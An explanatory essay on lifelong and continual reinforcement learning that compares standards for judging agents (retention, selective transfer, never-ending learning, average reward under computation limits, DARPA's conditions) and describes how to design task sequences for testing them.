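# Lifelong learning in reinforcement-learning agents: building and judging retention, selective transfer and their interaction

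## The three requirements and where they come from

Lifelong learning is the part of machine learning that studies systems that meet many tasks in sequence and carry knowledge from one to the next. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Researchers call the combination either "lifelong" or "continual" reinforcement learning. In *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) find that "lifelong" puts more emphasis on adapting quickly to new tasks and "continual" on protecting old skills, but they treat both as one subject.

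A common definition requires a lifelong-learning system to retain what it has learned, transfer the relevant part of that knowledge to new tasks, and ensure that retention and transfer work together. The wording comes from a short 2013 position paper about machine learning in general, so some of its terms need to be adapted for reinforcement-learning agents.

### Agents, tasks and lifetimes

The owner of a household robot might ask it to find a mug in the kitchen, some weeks later to find the car keys in the hall, and later still to find the mug again. The program that controls the robot is the agent. At each step, the agent is in some state (such as the robot's position and sensor readings), chooses an action such as turning left, and receives a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on states. The return is the sum of rewards over time, usually discounted so that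 later rewards count for less.

*A Lifelong Learning Perspective for Mobile Robot Control* (Thrun, 1994) describes a real robot, Xavier, with almost exactly this task. Xavier had to find a marked object in a laboratory, choosing one of seven motions every three seconds. It received a reward of +100 for halting in front of the marker and −100 for losing sight of it. Rewards were discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a success five steps away counted as 100 × 0.9⁵, or about 59, and a success ten steps away as about 35. A policy that maximises this return therefore also favours shorter routes.

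Researchers usually model a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. For a task without a fixed end, Pan and colleagues write it as ⟨S, A, R, T, ρ₀, γ⟩. S and A are the possible states and actions. R gives the reward for an action in a state, T gives the probability of each next state (the task's dynamics), ρ₀ describes where the agent starts, and γ is the discount factor. The value of a policy π is its expected return:

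V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], summed from t = 0 onward.

Learning the task means finding a policy with as high a value as possible. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The partially observable version of the model, which separates the true state from what the agent observes, fits most real robots better because their sensors miss part of the state. For example, a camera cannot see into a closed cupboard.

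A lifetime is one complete run through a sequence of such tasks. In the most general model Pan and colleagues describe, every component of the MDP may change at every moment. Practical benchmarks instead divide the agent's experience into segments, keep the task constant within each one, and change the reward or the dynamics between segments, often without changing the states and actions. Asking the household robot for keys instead of a mug changes the reward, while waxing the floor changes the dynamics. Each change of task is called a task boundary. Designers differ on whether to announce these boundaries and on how long each task lasts. Bossens and Sobey (2021), in *Lifetime policy reuse and the importance of task capacity*, present tasks in random order and in blocks so short that the agent may not finish learning one before the next begins.

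### Forgetting and transfer

Suppose the robot's policy is a neural network trained first on the mug and then on the keys. *Learning on the Job* (Liu, 2020) explains that learning the new task tends to change the connection weights the network had settled on for the old one, so performance on the old task falls. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Freezing the weights would prevent it, but then the robot would never learn about the keys. The need to protect old knowledge (stability) while remaining able to learn (plasticity) is called the stability-plasticity dilemma.

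In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways an agent can fail, forgetting and loss of plasticity. In the second, changes left over from earlier learning gradually make the agent worse at learning. The paper also lists some easy ways to make an agent look stable. The agent can stop updating, which sacrifices plasticity. It can also replay all its past experience or keep a separate model for every task, but then storage and computation grow without limit. An agent using either of these last two methods would pass a retention test that ignores storage and computation.

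Transfer is the effect of learning one task on performance in another. Forward transfer runs from earlier tasks to later ones. For example, if the robot learned to get round a table while searching the kitchen, it can use that skill when it starts on the hall. Forward transfer is negative when the earlier learning hurts performance on the later task. Bossens and Sobey's test for this compares the agent's reward on the new task with the reward of a policy trained on that task alone. Backward transfer runs from later learning to earlier tasks, and it is positive if practice in the hall makes the robot better at finding the mug. Forgetting is negative backward transfer, and *Lifelong Robotic Reinforcement Learning by Retaining Experiences* (2021) uses the two terms interchangeably.

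Retention and transfer are hard to separate in practice. The survey *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks* (2022) notes that most work treats preventing forgetting only as a way to maintain scores on old tasks. In many cases, preventing forgetting also helps with new tasks, because the agent keeps more general knowledge that suits many of them. This is a reason to make the interaction between retention and transfer a separate requirement.

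### From robots of the 1990s to "Definition 1"

The early work was mostly about transfer. In Thrun's 1994 experiments, the robot Xavier first learned "action models", networks that predict what the sensors will report after each motion. These do not depend on where the marker is, so the robot could use them in any search. It learned to reach a fixed target in fewer than 19 episodes with the models, compared with 24 without them. For targets in arbitrary places, the figures were 25 with the models and 35 without. These savings are modest and come from only seven learning experiments. Thrun also froze the action models before the search training began, so the experiments could not show whether the robot would forget them. His headline figure of under ten minutes of robot time to learn the task excludes the time spent collecting data for the models. That data eventually came to 3,000 examples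 from some 700 episodes, although most of those were a by-product of other experiments.

Thrun and Mitchell (1995), in *Lifelong Robot Learning*, argued that robots need such transfer to learn control in complex settings within a moderate time. Their tasks, on a HERO-2000 robot, included indoor navigation and a simple find-and-fetch job. Ring's dissertation, *Continual Learning in Reinforcement Environments* (1994), took a different approach, describing continual learning as the constant development of complex behaviours "with no final end in mind", each skill built on earlier ones. His agent CHILD, which he presented again in *CHILD* (1997), learned reinforcement tasks and then learned similar but harder ones even faster.

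The definition dates from a 2013 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Silver, Yang and Li (2013), in *Lifelong Machine Learning Systems*, took the name from Thrun, whose *Lifelong Learning Algorithms* (1998) had studied learners facing a stream of object-recognition tasks. They urged the field to move from single algorithms to whole systems that learn, retain and use knowledge over a lifetime. By their definition, lifelong machine learning considers systems that can learn many tasks, from one or more domains, over a lifetime. These systems "efficiently and effectively retain the knowledge they have learned" and use it to learn new tasks more efficiently and effectively.

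The three requirements appear a little after the two-sentence definition, as "essential ingredients": retention (or consolidation) of task knowledge, selective transfer of prior knowledge to new tasks, and a systems approach that ensures the effective and efficient interaction of the first two. Silver and colleagues say that prior work suggests this list. They do not derive it from the definition, which mentions neither selection nor interaction.

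Chen Tessler and colleagues merged the two passages in 2016, in a paper on an agent that learned reusable skills in the video game Minecraft. Their "Definition 1" keeps the idea of many tasks over a lifetime and requires a lifelong learning system to retain knowledge, transfer it selectively, and ensure that retention and transfer interact well, all efficiently and effectively. They credit the definition to the 2013 paper, and its content does come from there, but merging the passages made it stricter. A system that retains and reuses knowledge through two components that nobody has shown to work together could satisfy the two sentences from 2013 but would not meet Definition 1.

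Other authors borrowed less of the 2013 definition. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites Silver and colleagues only for the capability to learn many tasks over a lifetime, which comes from the definition's first sentence. Liu repeats a definition drawn from several earlier papers, including the 2013 one, in which a learner that has completed N tasks uses a knowledge base to help with task N+1 and then updates the knowledge base. This definition includes retention and transfer but doesn't require either to be efficient. Readers therefore can't assume that work citing the 2013 paper adopts all three requirements.

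### What "efficiently and effectively" demand

Silver and colleagues explain the two adverbs separately for retention and for transfer, which is the most useful part of the paper for testing an agent. They use "hypothesis" to mean whatever the system has learned for a task. For a reinforcement-learning agent, that is a policy or something used to compute one.

For retention to be effective, only hypotheses of acceptable accuracy should enter long-term memory, since a wrong one may take some time to correct. Storing a new hypothesis should not reduce its accuracy or that of the hypotheses already stored. Silver and colleagues also want consolidation, the writing of new knowledge into long-term memory, to make related old knowledge more accurate. In the terms used above, they want positive backward transfer between related tasks and no forgetting on any task. The accuracy requirement is hard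 to meet for an agent like Bossens and Sobey's, whose task may change before it has learned a good policy. The agent must then either store an unfinished policy or lose the experience.

Efficient retention means using little memory and time. The system's memory is finite, so it should duplicate as little information as possible. Our robot, for example, should not store forty separate accounts of how to get through a doorway. Storing knowledge should also take little computation and ideally happen online, while the agent is learning. Silver and colleagues concede that this may be impossible if the stored knowledge must be both compact and nearly free of error.

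Transfer is effective if the system learns a new task at least as well as it would have from that task's training examples alone. This requires selecting the most related prior knowledge. The standard also covers loss of plasticity, although Silver and colleagues do not discuss that failure by name. If the robot does worse on its fortieth search than a fresh copy of it would on the same search, it has not met the standard, whether because old knowledge misled it or because its network had become hard to train.

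Efficient transfer means that using prior knowledge should not lengthen learning and should preferably shorten it. Silver and colleagues say that transfer ought to reduce the computation needed for a new task, but acknowledge that researchers have rarely observed this in practice, because the system needs computation to look up stored knowledge and memory to hold what it finds. They also say that one kind of transfer often cuts training time substantially. These statements are consistent only if training time and total resource use are measured separately, and an evaluator would do well to measure them that way.

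In reinforcement learning, experience is a third resource to conserve. Thrun wanted transfer because robots are slow and real-world trials are expensive. Doubling an agent's computation to halve its number of trials may be well worthwhile on a physical robot but not in a fast simulator. Under the 2013 clause, which concerns computational time, the agent would be rated lower in both settings.

### Stored examples and stored models

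An agent can keep knowledge in two forms, and the choice determines which of these clauses are easy to meet. Functional knowledge is the training examples themselves, such as the robot's log of states, actions and rewards from its search for the mug. It is accurate because it leaves nothing out, but it takes a lot of space. Representational knowledge is the model learned from the examples, such as the weights of the trained network. It is compact and generalises beyond those examples.

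Transfer has the same two forms. In representational transfer, the system starts a new task from an old model, for instance by copying the mug network and training it further on the keys. In functional transfer, examples from related tasks shape the learning of the new one, typically because one network has to learn several tasks at once through shared internal features. Silver and colleagues cite evidence that representational transfer is often faster but seldom gives a better final result, and that functional transfer is somewhat more accurate. Their explanation is that an inherited model can hinder learning when the new task needs features that the old one lacked.

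They then point out that a system may keep knowledge in one form and transfer it in the other. Silver's own earlier systems, built from two neural networks, did this by "task rehearsal":

1. After learning a task, the system saves the model and not the examples.
2. When a new task arrives, it feeds inputs to the saved model and records the outputs, which gives it a set of artificial examples of the old task.
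3. The short-term network trains on these together with the real examples of the new task, and the features that the tasks share carry the transfer.
4. The long-term network then absorbs the new task in the same way, rehearsing the old ones so as not to lose them.

This is their best argument for the systems view. The system stores knowledge in a compact form and transfers it in a more accurate one, and the benefit comes from converting one into the other. Testing only the store or only the learning algorithm would miss that benefit.

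The scheme developed in supervised learning, where an example is an input with its correct answer. In reinforcement learning, stored experience reflects the dynamics and rewards of the task it came from. *Lifelong Robotic Reinforcement Learning by Retaining Experiences* warns that naive training on old samples gives a biased result when the tasks' dynamics or rewards differ. Functional knowledge is therefore "pure" only with respect to its own task. The robot's log of the mug search, for example, records that search accurately, but it is full of rewards for approaching mugs, which another task may not give.

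### The case against, and what remains unmeasured

Silver and colleagues base their call for whole systems partly on a theoretical argument. No learning algorithm is best for every problem, so a learner needs an inductive bias, which is a reason beyond the data to prefer one hypothesis to another. Earlier tasks are a natural source of this bias.

One objection is that machine learning should study the fundamental principles of learning and leave the engineering of systems to others. The reply is that retention and transfer are constraints on any learning agent, so they narrow the choice of learning methods and may determine which representation an algorithm should use. That is a good reason for algorithm designers to care about lifelong learning, but a weaker reason for them to build whole systems, since they could accept the constraints and still study algorithms one at a time.

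The other objection is the amount of experimental work. Silver and colleagues grant that this has put researchers off, and estimate that testing on sequences of tasks multiplies the work by about ten. They reply that it is difficult but not impossible, and that shared software and methods would reduce the work as more people joined in. This has partly happened, and Pan and colleagues describe shared benchmarks with standard scores. But Meinert and colleagues, writing in October 2026, find that each benchmark isolates only some of the properties a lifelong agent needs. They list ten such properties and know of no published evaluation that shows all ten in one agent.

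The 2013 paper states the problem formally. Given a learning algorithm L, a bias B drawn from stored knowledge, and a set of examples S, the learner must find a hypothesis or policy h that L, B and S together support, such that h(x) = y for every input x and its correct output y. Silver and colleagues add that this support is weaker than logical entailment, because B may supply only some of the assumptions needed to deduce h. The statement specifies precisely how old knowledge enters the learning of one new task. It doesn't cover two of the three requirements, because it contains no sequence of tasks, no memory limit and no term for the accuracy of old knowledge afterwards. It also fits reinforcement learning badly, because it pairs each input with a correct action, whereas reward does not identify the correct action.

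Later papers defined a formal objective over the agent's whole lifetime. *Lifelong Policy Gradient Learning of Factored Policies for Faster Training Without Forgetting* (2020) defines a sequence of MDPs and has the agent maximise its expected discounted return averaged over all of them. *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (2025) likewise sets the goal of maximising expected performance over a lifetime of sequential tasks. Unlike the 2013 definition, this kind of objective gives an agent a score. But the score alone doesn't show how well the agent retained old tasks, because quick learning of new tasks can offset losses on old ones.

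The 2013 definition has the opposite weakness, because it separates the requirements but gives almost no quantities for them. Silver and colleagues do not say how accurate long-term memory must be, how to measure whether two tasks are related, or how many tasks make a lifetime. Their most specific limit is a preference that time and memory grow no faster than polynomially with the number of tasks and the size of the data, which would still allow a store far too large for a household robot. They also doubt that a system should decide explicitly whether it is practising an old task or learning a similar new one, and suggest treating knowledge as a continuum. That may be sensible design, but it leaves the tester without a clear count of tasks.

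Interaction, the third requirement, has no measure. A robot that fails at its fortieth search may have lost the knowledge it needed, kept it but failed to find it, or found it and been misled by it. Silver and colleagues offer no test to distinguish these cases.

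## Deciding what the agent must achieve

A builder first has to decide what counts as success, and the three requirements of 2013 are only one possible standard. In *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) describe two agents that predict electricity prices in a market with two seasons, each with its own pattern. The larger agent learns and stores both patterns, and eventually stops changing. The smaller one has room for only one pattern, so it relearns the current pattern each time the season changes. Judged by retention, the larger agent is the better lifelong learner. But Kumar and colleagues count only the smaller one as a continual learning agent, because the larger one finishes learning.

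Each verdict is correct by its own standard. Besides the 2013 list, a builder can require that the agent never stop learning, that it earn as much reward per step as its computation allows, or that it meet the conditions of a programme run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency.

### The case for the three requirements

The three requirements suit an evaluator who must diagnose an agent's faults as well as score it, because an agent that forgets needs a different fix from one that cannot reuse what it remembers. They also suit a test of limited length, because after ten tasks, for example, the evaluator can return to each one and measure how much the agent has retained. Pan and colleagues describe this as the usual procedure, with success depending on performance over the whole task history and not just on the final task.

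Builders also rarely know which tasks will come back. Baker, New and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, distinguish lifelong learning partly by the deployed system's lack of prior knowledge about how many tasks it will meet, how they are structured, how long they will last and how likely they are to recur. An agent that discards a skill under those conditions risks needing it later.

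A plain retention test has the weakness of giving every old task the same weight. Kumar and colleagues imagine a system that answers questions about computer repairs. As a new computer model replaces an old one, people ask less about the old one, and the system could put the memory it uses for that knowledge to better use. But it would still score lower on a retention test for forgetting the old model.

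### Agents that never stop learning

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) informally define a reinforcement-learning problem as continual if the best agents never stop learning. They object to the idea that learning is a search for a solution and can stop once the agent finds one. The hard part is defining "stop learning" without looking inside the agent.

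They begin by treating an agent purely as behaviour. A history is the sequence of everything the agent has done and observed so far, and an agent is a function that gives the probability of each next action for every history. Any learning the agent does is already part of this function. The definition then takes five steps:

1. Choose an agent basis, which can be any non-empty set of agents. A natural choice is a set of fixed policies, such as all the settings of the weights in a particular neural network.
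2. Define a learning rule, which picks one member of the basis after each history. For the network, gradient descent is such a rule, since it moves from one setting of the weights to another in response to experience.
3. The basis "generates" an agent if some learning rule over the basis reproduces that agent's behaviour in every history that can occur. We can then view the agent as searching through the basis.
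4. The agent "reaches" the basis if there is at least one possible history after which it behaves like a single member of the basis for ever. At that point its search has stopped.
5. An agent is a continual learner, relative to a basis, if the basis generates it and it never reaches the basis. A problem is continual if this holds for all of the best available agents.

Suppose the household robot has two base policies, "kitchen first" and "hall first", and after each search there is a one-in-ten chance that someone moves the mug to the other room. The robot starts each search in the room where it last found the mug. Because the mug can always move again and the robot will then change rooms, it never settles on one base policy for good, which makes it a continual learner. Its rule picks the right room 90% of the time, while either fixed policy does so only 50% of the time. No agent that settles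 can therefore be among the best, so the problem is continual too. If the owner always kept the mug in the kitchen, "kitchen first" would be right every time and the best agents could stop learning.

Abel and colleagues ran a larger version of this test. Their environment contained ten MDPs with the same states and actions, and switched between them with probability 0.001 at each step. The agent could not see which MDP was active. The researchers compared two forms of Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each state. One kept a constant step size of 0.1, so new experience always changed its estimates, and the other gradually reduced its step size to zero. The version that kept learning earned more reward on average over 250 runs, which they call unsurprising.

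Whether an agent counts as a continual learner depends on the choice of basis. If the robot's basis gains a third member, the policy "start where the mug last was", the robot behaves exactly like one member of the basis from its first search. It has therefore reached the basis and is no longer a continual learner, although its behaviour has not changed. Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from a special case, every continual problem stops being continual under some other choice of basis. They argue that any definition involving "learning" and "convergence" probably needs an arbitrary reference point, and that in practice the available memory and computation narrow the choice. That is a fair answer for a designer who has already chosen a network, but a judge comparing two designs should make both builders declare their basis beforehand.

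This is a poor acceptance test for two further reasons. First, it depends on the agent's behaviour over an unlimited future, which no finite trial can observe, and Abel and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether an agent reaches a basis. Second, a continual learner need not perform well. A robot that changed rooms every hundred searches, whatever it found, would qualify. The definition relies on the word "best" to exclude such agents but does not specify how to measure performance. Meinert and colleagues add conditions on the trial itself, including declared resource limits, and describe their ten properties as desirable rather than necessary.

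The definition is most useful for deciding what kind of problem the builder has. It applies to a world that drifts without clear task boundaries, where "performance on old tasks" has no obvious meaning. To use it, the builder must also consider whether any fixed policy would be good enough, which is worth knowing before building an agent that learns after release.

### Learning for ever and keeping nothing

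An agent can keep learning without retaining anything. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) studied "tracking", in which an agent follows whatever solution is best at the moment instead of converging to one. It showed that tracking can beat every converging algorithm even on a problem that never changes.

Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, describes the experiment in detail. An agent wanders at random among twenty places, ten in a black region and ten in a white one, and sometimes looks at the colour. Its job is to predict the probability that it will see black. Its entire memory is one number, w, which a logistic function converts into a probability y. After each look it makes the update

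w ← w + α(s − y),

where s is 1 for black and 0 for white, and α is the step size. An agent that converges ends up predicting about 50% everywhere, with an average loss of 0.69 per look (the natural logarithm of 2, and lower is better). With a large step size, a few looks are enough to swing the prediction towards the colour of the current region. An agent that looked on 80% of steps cut its loss to 0.10 at α = 8. Agents that looked on 50% and 20% of steps reached 0.24 and 0.45 at α = 4. Still larger step sizes did worse than converging, because the agent became so confident in one region that it took many looks to correct itself in the next.

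The tracking agent never settles on a fixed prediction, so relative to a basis of fixed predictions it is a continual learner in Abel and colleagues' sense. But each time it crosses into the white region, it overwrites what it had learned about the black one. Koop calls tracking "forgetting by interference". The agent would fail any test of retention that treated the two regions as separate tasks.

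In Koop's experiments with the board game Go, learning during play worked well, but combining it with retained knowledge worked better. On a 5×5 board, one program started each game with no knowledge and learned during play by simulating continuations from the current position. It won most of its games against a program that had converged on a single solution, despite having less learning time overall. But a program that combined a long-term memory with a tracking short-term memory was stronger than a program with either memory alone. Old knowledge stayed useful because positions in Go have enough in common.

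### Reward per step under a limit on computation

Kumar and colleagues propose one objective to replace the list of separate virtues. The agent should maximise its long-run average reward,

r̄ = lim inf E[ (1/T) Σₜ Rₜ₊₁ ], summed from t = 0 to T − 1, as T goes to infinity,

subject to a limit on how much computation it may use at each step. The "lim inf" covers cases in which the average keeps oscillating, and takes the lowest level it keeps returning to. The limit on computation is essential. With unlimited computation and memory, an agent could store everything and retrain from scratch after every observation, and neither forgetting nor loss of plasticity would be a problem.

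The case for this standard is that it judges each design choice, whether it serves retention, fast relearning or transfer, by how much it adds to future reward. Forgetting something that never recurs loses no reward, and forgetting something that does recur may lose little if the agent relearns it quickly. Kumar and colleagues compare this to a software engineer who has forgotten a programming language and picks it up again for a year-long project. The agent can also gain by predicting what will recur, such as questions about ice cream in summer, and retaining only that.

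Kumar and colleagues illustrated these points in 2023 with a supervised task, recognising handwritten digits. Each task scrambled the pixels and labels in its own way, so learning one helped little with another. The first scrambling came back in every other block, and the rest appeared only once. One agent could store a million past examples and another only a thousand, but both made one training update per step. The agent with the small store forgot the scramblings that never returned, while the one with the large store remembered them. Their average accuracy was similar, although a conventional retention test would have scored them very differently. Kumar and colleagues also report that an agent can do well after forgetting the recurring task if it relearns quickly, and that forgetting may even help when computation is very limited.

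The big world hypothesis holds that agents will always face such limits. Khurram Javed presented it in a 2023 talk and later wrote a paper on it with Richard Sutton. Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, summarises it as the claim that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the optimal policy. If so, an agent may need to keep learning even in a world that doesn't change. In a minimal example from Kumar and colleagues, an agent predicts a string of bits in which each bit differs from the previous one with a fixed but unknown probability. An agent with ample memory can estimate that probability and then stop learning, but one with a single bit of memory does best by storing the latest observation and overwriting it at every step, indefinitely.

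A builder who adopts this standard has to choose the limit. Kumar and colleagues deliberately leave its form open, though they usually assume a fixed number of arithmetic operations per step. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object that such explicit limits can be ad hoc and may reduce the benefit of scaling up an agent. They propose a setting in which an agent of any capacity is limited because it is part of the environment. This answers the theoretical objection, but someone buying an agent for a particular computer already has a limit and can state it.

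Averaging over an infinite future also causes practical problems. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that behaves badly for its first 10,000 steps can get the same score as one that never does. They suspect that this matters less when agents must keep learning, since slow learners then lose reward repeatedly. In *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning Should Be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) add that the measure works only if the long-run average does not depend on where the agent starts, a condition that fails when some mistakes are irreversible. If the household robot can fall down the stairs and break, its average depends heavily on whether it has already done so. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) go further. They list the use of the expected sum of rewards as the main measure among four foundations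 of ordinary reinforcement learning that they consider antithetical to continual reinforcement learning. The other three are the MDP, the focus on optimal policies, and benchmarks built from episodes.

### Is retention a goal or a means?

Suppose two tasks alternate in blocks of 1,000 steps. An agent earns a reward of 1 per step once it has learned the current task, and learning or relearning a task takes 200 steps without reward. An agent that forgets each task while doing the other earns 800 per block, an average of 0.8 per step. An agent that retains both tasks spends 200 steps learning each one only once, so its long-run average is 1.0. Over a short lifetime of ten blocks, it spends 400 of its 10,000 steps learning and averages 0.96.

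Now suppose that every block brings a new task unrelated to the earlier ones. Both agents spend 200 steps learning each one and average 0.8, so retention does not improve performance.

The general formula is short. If blocks last L steps, relearning costs c steps and a fraction r of blocks bring back a task the agent has already learned, retention raises average reward by

r × c / L.

In the alternating case this is 1 × 200 / 1,000 = 0.2. If relearning took only 20 steps, the gain would be 0.02. Storing old skills would then do more harm than good if it reduced reward by more than 0.02 per step, for example by taking up capacity the agent needs for the current task.

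If reward per step is all that matters, retention matters only as a means to it. But the calculation omits three things a builder should consider. First, old knowledge may speed up the learning of new tasks. If it cut the 200 steps to 150, keeping it would be worth 0.05 per step even if no task ever recurred. Second, the builder may not know r, and a skill that looks useless after one year may be needed in the next. Third, averaging counts 200 steps of failure the same whatever the agent fails to do. Those steps matter little if the robot is looking for a mug, but they matter a great deal if it has forgotten how to stop when a child is in the way.

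One could deal with the last problem by heavily penalizing such failures, which would make retention a means again. But the builder would then have to set a penalty for every lapse in advance and estimate how often it might happen. Requiring the skill outright is often easier. I would therefore treat retention as a means by default, and as a goal when someone relies on a particular old skill or nobody can estimate how likely the task is to return.

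### The DARPA programme's conditions

DARPA started its Lifelong Learning Machines programme in 2018. Its evaluators had to judge systems that separate teams had built for different simulated worlds, and they treated each one as a black box. Baker and colleagues set out three conditions, which they call necessary and sufficient:

- Continuous learning: the system learns from a changing stream of new and recurring tasks, and consolidates new information while coping with noise and irrelevance.
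- Transfer and adaptation: as learning goes on, the system does better on average on the next task it meets, whether new or known, and keeps up its performance when the current task changes rapidly.
- Scalability: the system can go on learning for an arbitrarily long lifetime with limited memory, time and other resources.

For an outside judge, this list has two advantages over the 2013 one. It makes limited resources a condition, so a system that keeps a separate model for every task cannot pass on its scores alone. It also covers changes within a task, which the 2013 list leaves out. Like Silver and colleagues, Baker and colleagues regard lifelong learning as a property of the whole system, but they do not make the interaction of retention and transfer a separate condition.

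They describe the conditions as partially independent and say that a system can demonstrate lifelong learning in one but not another. If each condition is necessary, however, such a system has shown only part of what lifelong learning requires. No test can cover an "arbitrarily long" lifetime, so the evaluator has to extrapolate from how resource use grows.

The alternating tasks show how this standard differs from average reward. The forgetful agent fails on transfer because it scores 0.8 in every block and never improves. The agent that retains both tasks passes. When every task is new and unrelated, both agents stay at 0.8 and fail, even if 0.8 is the most any agent could earn. The DARPA conditions therefore make sense only for tasks that have something in common.

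### Should deployed agents keep learning?

Behdin and colleagues apply the idea of endless learning to products. They write that most deployed agents follow a "train-then-fix" pattern, in which engineers freeze the policy at release and retrain it once performance drops. Their argument covers "measurable deployment", where the agent lacks the capacity or resources to find an optimal policy but receives a trustworthy reward signal after release. They exclude cases such as checkers, which a program has already solved.

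Some researchers argue that when agents are deployed where their performance can be measured, the best ones never stop learning, because the world changes in four ways. The agent's own actions change it, as when a recommendation system shifts its users' tastes. Outside causes such as seasons and wear also change it. People revise the agent's goals, and situations arise that training did not cover.

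Their main examples are commercial. Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from users' responses, updating every 1.5 to 2 hours. It showed 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that updates its matching of drivers to riders from live results, which brought in more than $30 million of extra revenue a year. These results show that continual updating can work at scale. However, they do not separate the benefit of continuing to learn from the benefit of having learned from real users in the first place, and they do not measure whether either system kept its older skills.

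A small simulation isolates the effect better. An agent must swing a pendulum upright while the pendulum's joint slowly rusts. Behdin and colleagues compared an agent that kept learning for 250,000 steps with copies of its policy frozen every 30,000 steps. The later frozen copies did as well as the learner when there was no rust, but fell behind when there was, because they had not learned to apply enough force. The researchers note that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap.

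The best objection is that periodic retraining already amounts to continual learning. Behdin and colleagues accept that their definition allows it as a learning rule, but reply that it usually leaves humans to decide when and how the agent changes. Yet Cursor Tab itself is retrained on a short cycle of releasing a model, collecting data and releasing another. How often to update and who should decide remain in dispute, and requiring an agent never to stop learning doesn't resolve either question.

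Safety strengthens the objection, because engineers can test a frozen version, including on old skills, before they release it. Behdin and colleagues answer that fixed policies degrade or need human intervention, which carries its own risks. This is a good argument against freezing a policy for years, but a weaker one against replacing it every day after new tests. Kumar and colleagues offer a stronger argument against retraining, based on the computation it requires. A company that trains a new price model from scratch each month on the last twelve months of data wastes the computation it spent on earlier models, and its model can never learn a skill that requires more than a year of data. A builder can check this argument by comparing retraining with continual learning at equal computation.

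### Which standard for which use

The three requirements are the best starting point for recurring tasks because they show whether a failure comes from lost knowledge or poor reuse. The builder should also estimate r × c / L before adding a large memory. The DARPA conditions are a good alternative if the tasks are related and the judge is comparing systems from several suppliers.

A drifting world needs a different test. The pendulum's joint will not become clean again, so skill at handling the old friction has little value. The builder can use Abel and colleagues' definition to decide whether any fixed policy would be good enough, then score the candidates by the reward they earn as the world changes. The score should cover a stated period, including the early steps, so that a slow start lowers it.

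When memory is tight, the most useful standard is average reward under an explicit memory limit, because the agent must give something up and the score reflects how well it chose. Tasks in the trial must return as often as they do in actual use. A trial that repeats every task equally often will favour agents that remember too much.

If a contract requires the agent to keep old skills, retention should be a separate requirement, with a minimum score for each skill and regular checks even on those that nobody has used lately. A lifetime average can hide the loss of a rarely used skill. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, point out that research on continual reinforcement learning has almost exclusively optimised expected performance, and they develop measures that also account for risk. Such measures can give bad outcomes more weight, but a customer who has paid for a particular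 skill still needs that skill tested.

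## Setting up the task sequence and the comparison agents

Once a builder has chosen a standard, the tester designs a sequence of tasks in which an agent could fail to meet it. A household robot that faces forty tasks once each never has to relearn anything, and if all forty are alike, it never has to leave out old knowledge. The tester therefore has to build both demands into the sequence, and should settle the details before seeing any results.

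### Choosing tasks with known relations

Four tasks are enough to show the idea. The robot first learns to find a mug in the kitchen. The second task, finding keys in the same kitchen, is related because the robot can reuse what it learned about the room's layout. The third, sorting laundry by colour, is unrelated. The fourth conflicts with the first because the mug is now in the hall and every trip to the kitchen reduces the reward.

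The keys task shows whether the robot transfers what it has learned. The laundry and moved-mug tasks show whether it selects what to reuse, because a robot that reuses everything it knows will waste time on them. If every task were a search of the same kitchen, indiscriminate reuse would look like good selection.

Testers can measure these relations. In *Continual World*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) trained a network on one robot-arm task, then on a second, and compared its progress on the second with that of a network that started fresh. They did this for every ordered pair of ten tasks. Few pairs showed negative transfer, and the harm was small. Some tasks, such as unplugging a peg, benefited from almost any preceding task.

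Such a table takes a lot of computation to fill. At a million steps per task, ten initial runs and a hundred continuations take 110 million steps, over five times the length of the benchmark's main sequence, even before any repeats to average out noise. In *L2Explorer*, Johnson, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) propose a method that needs less computation, which is to compare the settings that generate the tasks, such as the probabilities that govern where objects appear. They warn that tasks that look similar to a person may not help each other, and that similarity can depend on the learning algorithm. A tester could use the settings to pick out possibly related tasks, then measure only the pairs that matter most. It is better to make those measurements with a standard comparison agent, since a tested agent that is bad at reuse would make related tasks look unrelated.

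### Order, length and repetition

Transfer can occur from the mug task to the keys task but not in reverse, so a single fixed order reveals only some of the possible effects. Using a different random order in each lifetime keeps the result from depending on one lucky sequence.

Baker and colleagues used two main kinds of sequence. In a condensed scenario, each task has one learning block, long enough to master it. In a dispersed scenario, the agent gets the same total experience in shorter blocks, typically a third as long. It goes through the whole set three times, in a new random order each time. If each task name below stands for 100 practice searches or sorting rounds, three tasks might give these two lifetimes:

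- Condensed: test → mug, mug, mug → test → keys, keys, keys → test → laundry, laundry, laundry → test.
- Dispersed: test → mug → test → keys → test → laundry → test → keys → test → laundry → test → mug → test → laundry → test → mug → test → keys → test.

The condensed lifetime tests retention more cleanly, because the robot has gone 600 rounds without practising the mug task by the final test. But it never trains on that task again, so the tester can't see whether it would relearn the task faster than it first learned it. The dispersed lifetime shows relearning and the effect of frequent changes, but its final scores are harder to interpret as retention because only one block separates the last mug practice from the end. Running both kinds of sequence lets the tester measure all of these.

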